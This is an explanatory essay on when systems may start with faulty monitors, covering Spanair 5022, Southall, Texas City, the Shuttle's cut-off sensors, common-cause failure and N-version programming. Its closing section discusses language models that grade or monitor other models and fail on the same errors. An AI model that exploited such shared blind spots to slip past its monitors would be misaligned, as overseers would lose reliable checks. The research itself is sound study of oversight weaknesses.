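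CIAIAC ruled out a dead coil and a lost power supply, either of which would have disabled both functions. The coil worked in the tests. Other relays on the same supply appeared to have had power before take-off, since both engines idled at the normal speed for an aircraft on the ground and nobody had mentioned a stall-warning failure light.

Maintenance records point more strongly to the relay, R2-5. Over 15 years, operators of more than 100 aircraft in the MD-80 family recorded 26 cases of probe heating on the ground. Replacing the relay cured the fault in 25 of them. Boeing, which had taken over responsibility for the design, had 90 relevant cases and traced 72 to the relay. Technicians sometimes found the relay stuck in its flight position, and they had also traced some take-off warning failures to it. But nobody had tested the discarded relays, so the records cannot show how often one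 failure disabled both functions.

A broken wire or a faulty switch on the throttle levers could also have kept the warning from sounding, but the crash destroyed or badly damaged those parts. CIAIAC therefore stated that it could not reliably establish why the system had failed.

Two unrelated faults on one flight are less unlikely than they seem, which weakens the case for a single cause. The probe's overheating was visible each time it happened, but the warning system could have failed at any point since its last successful test. The two faults could therefore have begun at different times, even on different days if someone had skipped or misjudged that morning's test.

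COPAC's *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012), a review by Spain's professional college of commercial pilots, argued that parts of the official account led readers to misinterpret its conclusions. The college had an obvious interest in how much blame fell on the crew.

The uncertainty has limited bearing on a departure rule, because the technicians had a symptom that could mean the warning system had failed, and they could have tested that system before departure. They told investigators that they did not know of the connection. A test might have missed an intermittent fault, but it would have taken very little effort and made finding the fault considerably more likely.

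### Changes to the list and the warning system

The investigators found that experts disagreed about whether item 30.8 had applied. The lists defined equipment as inoperative if it did not serve its intended purpose or did not work consistently within its limits. The FAA, Boeing and Spain's aviation safety agency reasoned that a heater's purpose is to heat, so one that heats on the ground is not inoperative. CIAIAC thought that the heater's purpose was to heat in flight and stay off on the ground, so item 30.8 could apply.

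CIAIAC's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but it leads to a worse result in this case because it lets technicians defer a fault they have not diagnosed. Under the stricter reading, they would have had to consult the manuals. The authorities also disagreed on whether technicians should look for the cause of a fault before using the list. The Spanish agency thought they should, while the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) saw no clear safety benefit. CIAIAC preferred to try diagnosis and repair first, and it asked EASA to settle the matter.

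It also asked the FAA to add a test of the take-off warning system to items 30.8 and 34.9, like the one already in item 32.8. This is better than a general requirement to find the root cause, because a technician can carry out the test without understanding the relay. Finding the root cause would be much harder at a parking stand with passengers on board.

EASA had already acted in October 2008, requiring crews of these aircraft to test the warning system before every flight. The FAA recommended the test a week later, and CIAIAC urged the FAA to make it mandatory.

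The repair deadline was also a poor measure of the risk. The aircraft made five flights on 19 August. At that rate, it would make about 50 take-offs in ten days, and it needs the take-off warning for every one. A limit on the number of flights would track the exposure better than a limit on days.

Even after a test, the system can fail before take-off. The certifying authorities had treated it as a backup for the crew and classed it as non-essential, so designers did not have to provide a spare channel or an alert for its failure. Yet it was NO GO equipment on the master list, too important to fly without. CIAIAC called this inconsistent and recommended that no single failure should disable the system unless the crew receives a clear warning.

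Experience supports the stricter view. CIAIAC found 51 reports of take-off warnings in a database of incidents that pilots reported to NASA, and 27 of them involved attempts to take off in the wrong configuration. Pilots evidently sometimes forget to set the flaps, and the warning often alerts them.

However, a clear alert helps only if the crew obeys the list. On 5 June 2007, an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted and rolled violently from side to side, at times to about 60°, before the crew regained control and landed. Because of an open circuit breaker, half of the aircraft's systems were operating as if it were already flying, which disabled the take-off warning. According to CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007*, the crew had seen a stall-warning failure, a NO GO fault, before leaving Madrid earlier that day, and they broke a clear rule by departing without investigating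 it. The Spanair crew and technicians, by contrast, followed a rule that did not mention the connection they needed to know about.

### Southall and the isolated warning system

British trains have a simpler warning device, the Automatic Warning System (AWS). As a train approaches a signal, AWS sounds a bell in the cab if the line is clear and a horn if the driver must slow down or stop. If the driver does not acknowledge the horn, AWS applies the brakes. A fault in AWS can therefore hold the brakes on, so drivers have a control that isolates it, which in plant safety would be called a bypass.

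From 3 April 1978, British Railways did not allow trains fitted with the Automatic Warning System (AWS) to enter service with it isolated, according to an MoT report on a railway accident at Portsmouth in 1980. The Southern Region at first applied the rule only to locomotives, and in 1979 it began extending it to some of its other passenger trains. From March 1980, those trains could enter service only with the isolating control sealed in its working position. The seal made a bypass visible to the next driver, who had to switch AWS back on and tell a supervisor if the seal was missing and AWS was isolated.

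These rules governed the start of service. They are less useful when a train's AWS fails during a journey, with passengers on board and the nearest depot possibly hours away.

On 19 September 1997, a Great Western train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The driver told a signaller afterwards that AWS was isolated because of what he believed was a brake problem. He had been packing his bag when he saw the red signal in front of him. The train also had Automatic Train Protection, a newer system that can brake a train before it passes a red signal, but it was not in use.

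With either system working, the collision would have been very unlikely. AWS would have sounded its horn at the caution signals before the red one. Without it, the only protection was the driver's attention, and nobody else in the cab could correct a lapse.

Unlike the Spanair crew, the railway knew that its warning system was out of use. The Independent reported soon after the crash that the train's log book already recorded AWS as isolated when the driver took over at Cardiff. Its unnamed sources said the normal procedure was to continue to the destination and take the train out of service there. The BBC reported from John Uff's public inquiry that the company later admitted that its staff should have turned the train at Swansea and that nobody had assessed the risk of letting trains run without AWS. The company's lawyer added that the rail industry in general had failed to appreciate how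 important AWS was.

The train had a cab at each end, each with its own AWS, so turning it was a practical option that would have put the other cab in front for the journey to London. Swansea was also the natural place to decide, because the train was standing at a terminus, where a delay would have been inconvenient but safe.

"Continue to the destination" is a reasonable rule for a train that loses AWS between stations, because stopping on a busy main line can be dangerous and passengers have to get off somewhere. The rule is similar to a shutdown exemption for a reactor, and it has the same weakness as an exemption that doesn't specify where the shutdown must end. If each timetabled journey brings a new destination, the rule would let a train carry passengers all day with its warning system off.

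A limit based on place suits the hazard better than a ten-day limit, because the danger arises at each signal the train passes. But the place has to be specific. Under British rail standards, operators are now expected to prepare contingency plans for defective on-train equipment, so that a controller does not have to decide each case under pressure. For AWS, such a plan should name the stations where a train can come out of service or change ends, and require a lower speed or a second person in the cab until the train reaches one of them. It should also treat every reversal as a new entry into service, because reversing changes which cab leads and therefore which AWS protects the train.

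## When may a plant or rocket start with a faulty instrument?

Many chemical plants, unlike airliners and trains, cannot start with all their protection switched on. For example, if a device stops a pump whenever the flow is too low, the pump can never start, because there is no flow until it runs. Operators have to disable the device for the first few minutes. The rules for such plants must allow this without also allowing a start with a broken instrument.

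### Start-up and maintenance bypasses

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented systems, which are sensors, logic units and valves that automatically shut down a process when it becomes unsafe. The first edition dates from 2003. *EN 61511-1:2017* (2017), issued by Slovenia's standards body, SIST, is the European version of a 2016 revision. The trade website Instrumentation Tools defines a bypass as temporarily disabling a device for testing, maintenance or start-up.

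A start-up bypass differs from a maintenance bypass. Suppose a pump trips when its flow falls below 20 cubic metres an hour. A start-up bypass might block the trip until the flow reaches 25 cubic metres an hour or two minutes have passed, whichever comes first. If the flow is still too low after two minutes, the trip stops the pump. The flow meter works throughout, so an operator can watch the flow rise. During a maintenance bypass, a technician may have removed a failed meter. The operator then has neither a trip nor a reading, and the bypass has no set end.

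| | Start-up bypass | Maintenance bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Working | Broken, or out of service for testing |
| Reason for blocking the trip | The process cannot yet meet the normal limit | The reading is false or missing |
| When it should end | The process reaches its normal range, or a timer runs out | Technicians have repaired and tested the instrument |
| Suitable substitute | A person watching the same instrument | A different measurement |

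Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* says that many plants disable well-designed safety functions during start-ups, shutdowns and other transitions, and in practice rely on a team of operators, managers and specialists instead. The team depends on its instruments, so if the flow meter in the example gave false readings during a start-up bypass, both the automatic trip and the people replacing it would be useless.

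Schneider Electric quotes the standard's rules for operators in a manual for its Triconex safety systems. A plant may continue running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. This is stricter than the American nuclear start-up rule, which requires such measures only where appropriate. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last. They also need training on every bypass switch in their area.

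The safety consultancy Kenexis explains in a podcast that other clauses of the standard require a time limit as well as compensating measures. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from an American industry body, recommends locks or seals on bypass valves and passwords on programmable equipment to control who can create a bypass. It also recommends having enough spare devices that technicians can repair one without disabling the whole safety function. Instrumentation Tools adds that plants need a system for removing each bypass once it is no longer needed.

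The control-room display should also show operators any active bypass, because a written record is easy to overlook after a shift change. At Southall, the train kept running even though the log book listed the warning system as isolated.

Like nuclear repair deadlines, these controls do nothing about a broken alarm until someone notices it.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Workers had been restarting a unit after maintenance and were filling the raffinate splitter, a distillation tower that separates liquid hydrocarbons into lighter and heavier parts.

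Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues (2020) report in *Texas City Refinery explosion* that the crew judged the liquid level in the tower from a single transmitter. It used a weight called a displacer, which hangs in the liquid and seems lighter as the liquid rises around it. The transmitter converts this change into a level. The conversion depends on the liquid's density, because a denser liquid supports more of the weight. This transmitter was not calibrated for the liquid in the tower.

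The night crew stopped filling the tower when the transmitter showed 2.7 m, but the true level was 4 m. They had ignored a high-level alarm set at 2.3 m because their unofficial procedure was to fill the tower beyond the written guideline. A second alarm, set at 2.4 m, was faulty.

The crew had enough information to suspect the faulty alarm, because their transmitter showed the level above both alarm settings while only one alarm was active. Operators in a nuclear control room routinely compare readings to catch this kind of disagreement. But people soon stop paying attention to an alarm that sounds at every start-up, and they are then unlikely to notice that the other alarm is silent.

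Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* reports that BP's investigation found the tower's level indicator already read 100% when the day shift took over the tower.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:05 | The restart begins. |
| During the night | The crew stops filling at an indicated 2.7 m and leaves the high-level alarm active. |
| 09:52 | The day shift resumes feeding the tower at 20,000 barrels a day. |
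| 12:41 | The valve that lets heavy raffinate out of the tower opens. |
| 13:00 | The instruments register heavy raffinate leaving. |
| About 13:20 | The explosions begin. |

At that rate, about 2,600 barrels entered the tower between 09:52 and 13:00. The transmitter was completely submerged for at least the later part of this time. Even a well-calibrated displacer can't measure a level above its top, because it displaces no more liquid once it is covered. If the liquid then warms and becomes less dense, it buoys the displacer less, and the indicated level falls even while the true level rises.

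The tower flooded and the pressure in it rose too high (CSB, *Accident* page). The liquid escaped into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching releases, which held only about 390 barrels. The drum quickly overfilled, and the liquid shot out of its stack like a geyser and then exploded (CSB, 2025).

Seven months after the accident, the CSB's investigators had reached six preliminary findings. One was that the splitter should not have been started, because its level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*, 2005). In EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*, a BP spokesman said the company's team was still checking the spare high and low alarms when it wrote its interim report, and had assumed that they failed.

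The crew could have avoided the accident without knowing why the transmitter was wrong. Feed had been going in for three hours and no heavy raffinate had come out, so comparing the two flows would have shown that the tower was filling. The nuclear leak-detection example uses a similar substitute, a water balance. For a tower with a doubtful level gauge, the rule could require operators to compare the flows every half hour and stop the feed if nothing is leaving.

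### What the Shuttle's four sensors did

The Space Shuttle's computers normally shut down its main engines when it reached a set speed. If a leak or an engine fault used up propellant too quickly, the tank could run dry first. The engines' pumps would then spin faster and faster, and the engines could catch fire or explode. To prevent this, the Shuttle had four engine cut-off sensors near the bottom of its liquid hydrogen tank and four more for liquid oxygen.

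In *Lessons Learned from the Space Shuttle Engine Cutoff System (ECO) Anomalies*, Martinez and Welzyn explain how the shuttle's engine cutoff sensors worked. Each sensor contained a fine platinum wire whose electrical resistance was low in liquid hydrogen and higher when the wire was warm. An electronics box converted the resistance into a reading of "wet" or "dry". About ten seconds before the planned shutdown, the computers began to act on the readings, and they stopped the engines if two of the four sensors read dry. If a sensor already read dry when they began, the computers ignored it as faulty.

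A broken wire between the box and a sensor also produced a "wet" reading, so this dangerous failure looked the same as a tank with fuel in it. To tell the two apart before launch, engineers sent a test signal that should have made a healthy circuit read dry even while the sensor was covered. A circuit that still read wet had "failed wet". Three such failures would disable the cut-off, because only one sensor could then report a dry tank.

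If failures are independent, losing one sensor before launch matters less than it seems. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of failing wet during the flight. With four good sensors at launch, the system stops working if at least three fail, and the chance of that is about 4 in a million. With three, it stops working if at least two fail, and the chance is about 3 in 10,000. That is 75 times higher, but the failures cause harm only on a flight that also runs out of hydrogen.

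This calculation is no use if one fault can disable several sensors. *Engine Cut-Off Sensor Background* (Harwood, 2005) recounts that NASA's original rule allowed a launch with three of the four sensors working. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA required all four, because a single failure in an electronics unit could disable two. Engineers corrected that weakness before Discovery's flight of July 2005, the first since the loss of Columbia in 2003, and NASA nearly returned to the three-sensor rule straight away as a result. Martinez and Welzyn credit the agency's caution after Columbia with keeping the stricter rule, without which nobody would have investigated until several sensors failed together.

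### From four sensors to three

Two hydrogen sensors behaved erratically during a fuelling test in April 2005. Technicians replaced the electronics box and some wiring, and the next test was normal. NASA classed the problem as an unexplained anomaly that it had presumably fixed. On 13 July, with another electronics box and a new tank installed, a different sensor got stuck reading "wet", and NASA called off the launch.

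For the next attempt, managers approved a conditional version of the rule. Engineers swapped the wiring of sensors 2 and 4. If channel 2 failed again, the fault was probably in that channel's electronics. If the failure moved to channel 4, the fault was probably in the sensor that had failed before. In either case the launch could go ahead with three sensors, because the fault appeared to affect only one of the four. Any other failure would stop the countdown.

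This was a clever way to diagnose the fault during the countdown, but it assumed that the fault would stay in one circuit. An intermittent fault in a part shared by all four channels could appear in any of them. If it disabled one channel at random, it would have a 50% chance of hitting channel 2 or 4 and being mistaken for an isolated failure. Nothing failed, and Discovery launched on 26 July. Martinez and Welzyn think it may have flown with the faulty part.

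The failures went on for more than two years. They also affected a separate gauge, the "5% sensor", which showed when the tank was nearly empty and had no role in stopping the engines.

| Launch attempt | Cut-off sensors required | What failed during fuelling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2005, STS-114 | Four | One | Postponed |
| 26 July 2005, STS-114 | Three, if the failure fitted the expected pattern | None | Launched |
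| 4 July 2006, STS-121 | Four, or three on a second attempt | The 5% sensor | Launched |
| 8 September 2006, STS-115 | Four | One | Postponed |
| 9 September 2006, STS-115 | Three, by special permission | None | Launched |
| 6 December 2007, STS-122 | Three | Two, and the 5% sensor | Postponed |
| 9 December 2007, STS-122 | Four, plus the 5% sensor | One | Postponed |
| February 2008, STS-122 | Three | None | Launched |

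The unconditional rule of three goes back to 16 November 2006. By then NASA had tightened its tests of the electronics boxes and improved how the sensors were made, but it still did not know the cause.

### The arguments about the rule

*STS-114*, a NASA case study (Ransom, 2012), sets out several good reasons managers had for accepting three sensors in 2005. The hydrogen sensors had never had to stop the engines in the programme's history, and the Shuttle carried spare fuel. The failures appeared only when the tank was full of liquid hydrogen, so further testing required more fuellings, which were hazardous, and a tank could withstand only a limited number of them. If the fault lay in one tank, engineers might never see it by testing another.

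In an epilogue to the case study, Ransom writes that NASA brought the box's designer out of retirement, and the designer said he had included four sensors because nobody could repair one during a launch attempt. The fourth was a "ground throw away", and the flight needed only three. The wiring was also somewhat reassuring, because sensors 1 and 2 connected to the Shuttle through a different connector from sensors 3 and 4, and each sensor had its own circuit inside the box.

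The designer's explanation supports launching after an ordinary breakdown, but not after a fault that has already affected sensors 2, 3 and 4 at different times, because a spare is useful only if it doesn't have the same fault. The wires from all four hydrogen sensors, and from the 5% sensor, left the tank through a single connector in its wall. NASA's failure analysis listed this connector as a part whose failure could disable the whole system. A 2005 assessment of shared causes of failure had also warned of the danger, but many people in the programme thought it far too pessimistic.

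The low chance of needing the sensors was probably the strongest argument for launching. Martinez and Welzyn say most of those who accepted the risk relied on it. But the same argument would justify launching with two working sensors, or none, which NASA was not willing to do. If the agency believed that a flight needed a working cut-off system, it had to ask whether the unexplained fault could disable the system, and it could not answer that by counting the working sensors on launch day.

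The four-sensor rule was useful mainly because a single failure stopped the launch, which gave engineers a chance to find a bad connector before it disabled two or three circuits in flight. The fourth sensor itself gave almost no protection against this fault, because all four sensors shared the connector. Launching also destroyed the evidence, because the tank burned up in the atmosphere.

Laboratory work in late 2007 also showed that when a broken circuit reconnected, the box could send a false dry signal lasting 2 to 10 milliseconds. The Shuttle's computers sampled each channel every 40 milliseconds, so they would catch a single false signal 5% to 25% of the time, and at least one of five 10-millisecond signals about 76% of the time. After one such sample, the computers would record the channel as dry for the rest of the flight. If this happened to two channels in the last ten seconds,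 the engines would stop early, and a shutdown in roughly the first four of those seconds could destroy the Shuttle.

Launching with a broken sensor circuit meant that the vehicle had lost a spare and was also one further failure away from a false shutdown. NASA knew this before the December attempts but kept the rule of three because no cut-off sensor had failed on the previous four launches.

Engineers ended the test signal nine minutes before launch, and after that they could not distinguish a healthy wet reading from a failed one. To replace this check, NASA added voltage measurements that revealed most broken circuits. If one sensor had already failed, launch staff had to watch the voltages on the others from nine to five minutes before launch. This would have caught another circuit that failed in those four minutes, but not one that failed on the way to orbit.

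### Finding the connector

Investigators spent much of 2005 and 2006 studying the sensors themselves. Some had poorly crimped joints, and one theory was that such a joint could open in the cold and later reconnect. In December 2005 NASA tested 50 sensors in liquid hydrogen, and none failed. The tank project still began fitting sensors that had passed a detailed X-ray inspection. The 5% sensor, which was still the old kind, failed repeatedly in July 2006, and engineers thought this supported the theory. Two months later a newer cut-off sensor failed, which was evidence against it.

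They had also tested the tank connector, but not in the right way. In one test they removed a connector from an old tank but left behind its outer plug, which later turned out to be the faulty part. They also took apart the connector from the tank used in April 2005, cutting the wires to save the tank for flight. They found nothing obvious at the time, but when they re-examined the connector after the December 2007 failures, they saw cracks like those in the failed connector.

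On 6 December 2007 two sensors failed almost simultaneously, which was hard to explain as a coincidence of faults in separate circuits. For the next attempt, three days later, NASA required all four cut-off sensors and the 5% sensor to work. Only one cut-off sensor failed that day. The ordinary rule required just three working cut-off sensors, so it could have allowed a launch with the same bad connector that had disabled two sensors three days earlier. NASASpaceflight's *STS-122* (2007) then reported a plan to find the break by sending an electrical pulse down the wires and timing its reflection.

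Engineers did this during a fuelling test on 18 December, and the reflections pointed to the connector. Traces of silicone oil, grease, air or moisture had apparently collected on its pins. These substances do not conduct electricity at the temperature of liquid hydrogen, and as the parts cooled and shifted, the contacts moved onto the contaminated areas. *Shuttle Liquid Hydrogen (LH2) Engine Cut-Off (ECO) System Anomaly* (Stirling, 2008) describes trials with single pins in liquid nitrogen. Clean pins caused no trouble, wet pins lost contact briefly once, and pins with both grease and water mostly lost contact.

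The contacts recovered as they warmed up, so every inspection of an empty tank found a healthy circuit. Age may have made the problem worse. The connectors on tanks flown after the Columbia disaster had been plugged together for about 50 months on average, compared with 14 months for earlier tanks. The manufacturer had also changed the sockets and the silicone seal some years earlier. NASA soldered the pins to the sockets. Engineers on the Centaur rocket stage had made the same repair after similar trouble in the 1990s, but the Shuttle investigators had not known about it.

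### Starting without knowing the cause

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) considers when a damaged machine may keep operating with restrictions. Its main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, whose beams store enough energy to damage it. The collider may be able to keep running after losing a minor instrument if other tested channels still provide the protection. But operators may have to immediately withdraw permission to run if it loses a function that guards against a fast beam failure.

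The restricted mode must be shown to be safe, and Sakharov argues that an uncertain or misread equipment status is not evidence of that. A missing measurement does not mean that conditions are safe either. The Shuttle's electronics broke this principle, because they reported that fuel was present when a wire was broken. Sakharov also warns that a cleared alarm does not necessarily mean protection has returned. The Shuttle's circuits recovered every time the tank warmed up, and NASA launched in July 2005 largely because the fault did not come back.

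Sakharov's paper is a general framework that does not set CERN's rules or settle how much proof is enough. Requiring a full explanation before every start would be too strict. NASA could not reproduce the Shuttle's fault on demand, so that requirement might have grounded the Shuttle for more than two years over a backup system. Sakharov does not think every instrument fault needs the same response.

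A workable rule is that a crew who knows why an instrument failed can treat as lost only the equipment that the cause affects. Otherwise, they should assume that everything sharing a part with the instrument may fail too, and start only if those failures would be acceptable. Martinez and Welzyn similarly advise against relying on expected future performance after an unexplained failure, unless the consequences of being wrong are acceptable.

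At Texas City, this rule would have forbidden the start, or at least required another way to measure the level. The crew did not know that the transmitter was badly calibrated, and with one alarm broken and the other routinely ignored, they had nothing reliable to check it against. For Spanair 5022, the rule would have required a test of the take-off warning, because nobody knew why the probe was hot. The Shuttle case is less clear-cut, because NASA would have had to decide whether it was willing to fly with no hydrogen cut-off at all, relying on spare fuel and the rarity of leaks. A reasonable manager might have accepted that risk for a single flight, but the reconnection fault discovered in 2007 made the decision much harder to defend.

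Knowing the cause can also make a lenient rule reasonable. For the flight of February 2008, NASA again required only three sensors, as it had since November 2006. But Spaceflight Now reported before the launch that engineers had now found the shared fault and repaired it with solder, and that managers said they would check whether any new failure could affect the other sensors or came from a problem with the redesigned connector.

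## What changes when monitors can fail for the same reason?

A crew that starts up with one monitor out is trusting the remaining monitors, sometimes wrongly. Two or more components can fail from one shared cause, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. At Nine Mile Point, one dip in voltage shut off five power supplies, and the Shuttle's hydrogen sensors all depended on one faulty connector. This matters for any exemption because one monitor's failure is evidence that the others may have failed from the same cause.

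### The beta factor

Suppose a plant has two identical monitors, each with a 0.01 probability of being out at any moment. If they fail independently, the probability that both are out is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence in the simplest possible way. It divides each monitor's failures into those that also disable its partner, a fraction β, and those that affect one monitor alone. If Q is the probability that a given monitor is out, then

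probability that both are out ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. That is 11 times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes.

A designer needs that number, but a crew asking for an exemption needs another one, because it already knows that one monitor is out. The chance that the other is out as well is the joint probability divided by Q:

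probability that the second is out, given that the first is ≈ β + (1 − β)²Q

Under independence this is 1%. With β = 0.1 it is about 11%.

| β | Both of two monitors out | Second out, once the first is known to be out | All of three monitors out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.000001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 6% | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11% | 0.0010 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 30% | 0.0030 |

The last column shows that a third monitor of the same kind adds little. Under the model's assumption that a shared cause disables every copy, extra copies protect only against independent failures.

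More reliable monitors don't help the crew much either. If Q falls from 0.01 to 0.001, failures become rarer, but when one monitor fails, the chance that the second is also out is still about 10%. In the Grand Gulf study, the estimated chance of finding another failed service-water train was also about 10%.

### Why the cause comes first

The 11% chance that the second monitor is also out is an average of two situations. In nine cases out of ten, the first monitor failed for a reason that doesn't affect the second, which then has about a 1% chance of being out. In the tenth case, the cause was shared and the second monitor is certainly out. The crew can learn which situation it is in by finding the cause. If a fuse that serves only the first monitor has blown, the chance that the second is out is still about 1%. If both monitors were calibrated wrongly in the same way, the crew has no working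 monitor.

Testing the second monitor is often quicker than diagnosing the first, and it may be enough. If the test catches nine in ten faults, both private and shared, a pass reduces the 11% to about 1%. But if it catches every private fault and no shared ones, a pass lowers the figure only from 10.8% to 10.1%. Tests of the Shuttle's sensor circuits had this weakness, since the circuits passed every inspection done while the tank was warm.

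Some shared causes also take effect later. The dried-out batteries at Nine Mile Point did no harm until the voltage dipped. A crew that found one such power supply dead could have tested the other four, found them all working, and still lost them at the next disturbance. Starting up or shutting down may well cause that disturbance, so a successful test is better evidence that staying in the present mode is safe than that changing mode is.

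### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Spare pumps protect a plant partly because two pumps rarely wear out in the same hour. Programs don't wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes. *N-version programming* is an attempt to get the benefit of spares by having separate teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

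Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and published the experiment in full in January 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, all from the same specification, which they were told not to discuss with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that a shared set would not filter out common mistakes.

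Between May and September 1984, the researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed together often enough to be a problem. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

| Programs failing on the same test | Number of tests |
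|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, 1,255 tests caused at least two programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, about 126 tests would have done so. About one failure in five happened on a test that at least one other program also failed.

Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and copying does not explain the shared faults because they involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also puts them on a line.

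### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked without a proper development method, that the testing was too light and the program too small, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said UCLA's own experiments had produced different results.

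In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that they could find no evidence that the main UCLA study had tested for independence. That study counted identical faults, but a vote goes wrong whenever a majority of the programs fail on the same input, even if their faults look unrelated. Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of their own programs, which failed 0.07% of the time on average.

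The authors are describing their own dispute, so their account may be one-sided. But a NASA group led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from another project and also found that the failures were not independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the NASA study, points out that redundancy that protects against hardware wearing out does not necessarily protect against software failures, which come from design faults.

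The critics may still have been right that a better process would reduce shared failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. The argument was not over by 2005, when another critic, Michael Lyu, co-authored a further experiment. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk called fault correlation a "debatable topic".

Voting worked fairly well in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed 0.0007 of the time on average, and a group of three failed 0.00004 of the time, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about one in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times. So a second or third program is worth having, but multiplying the programs' failure rates together does not give a reliable estimate of how often the group will fail.

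### The NRC's policy on digital instruments

Nuclear regulators had to take a position on failures with a shared cause when plants began to replace analogue instruments with digital ones. A plant may run the same program in every channel of a protection system, so a mistake in that program could disable all the channels at once.

The earlier American policy, which the NRC summarised for the industry when it was considering a change, had four points. The first required assessing the proposed system's defence in depth and diversity to show that it dealt adequately with common-mode failures. *Diversity* means doing the same job by a different method, so that one mistake cannot defeat both. The second required analysing each common-mode failure for each event under evaluation.

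In August 2022, NRC staff asked the agency's commissioners to make its policy on common-cause failures more flexible. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) proposed letting applicants use risk-informed approaches to show that they had enough defence in depth. In some cases this could mean having no diverse automatic system. The proposal covered new and amended licences and design approvals for every type of nuclear plant.

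The NRC's commissioners issued their decision, *SRM-SECY-22-0076*, on 25 May 2023. Veil then wrote to the staff of the NRC's reactor office about the policy change, in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. A year later the NRC released *SRM-S22-0076-1* (2024), on the final revision of the guidance its reviewers use. That guidance covers failures caused by "latent design defects", which are mistakes present in every copy from the first day that have no effect until some input triggers them.

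Using risk information is sensible in principle, since a diverse backup costs money and introduces its own faults. But the calculation requires an estimate of the chance that one mistake disables everything, and plants have little experience of such failures. Two analysts could reasonably choose values that differ by a factor of ten.

The policy concerns how a plant is designed and licensed. A crew with a failed digital channel has the narrower question of whether they can rely on the other channels, and the answer again depends on the cause. A burnt-out power supply is no evidence of a mistake in the program, so the other channels are probably fine. But if the program went wrong, every channel running it has the same mistake. For that failure β is effectively 1, and the remaining channels are working only because they have not yet received the same input.

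### Do language models make the same mistakes?

AI developers also use one program to check another. Both are often large language models, the kind behind chatbots. One model may grade another's answers or monitor its actions for signs of danger. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the checker will miss errors it was meant to catch.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, where 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

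Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two strangers who both got an exam question wrong would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. Comparisons between pairs of models are therefore more informative than comparisons with random guessing. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even allowing for those factors. On Helm, sharing a company added only about 2 points, whereas making either model one standard deviation more accurate added about 5. Buying the second monitor from a different company may therefore reduce shared errors less than the buyer hopes.

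Kim and colleagues then used some models to judge the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes a mistake will mark the same mistake as correct. In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Part of this gap is harmless, since some applicants were unsuitable, but it suggests that 20 screeners may be little better than one.

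Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

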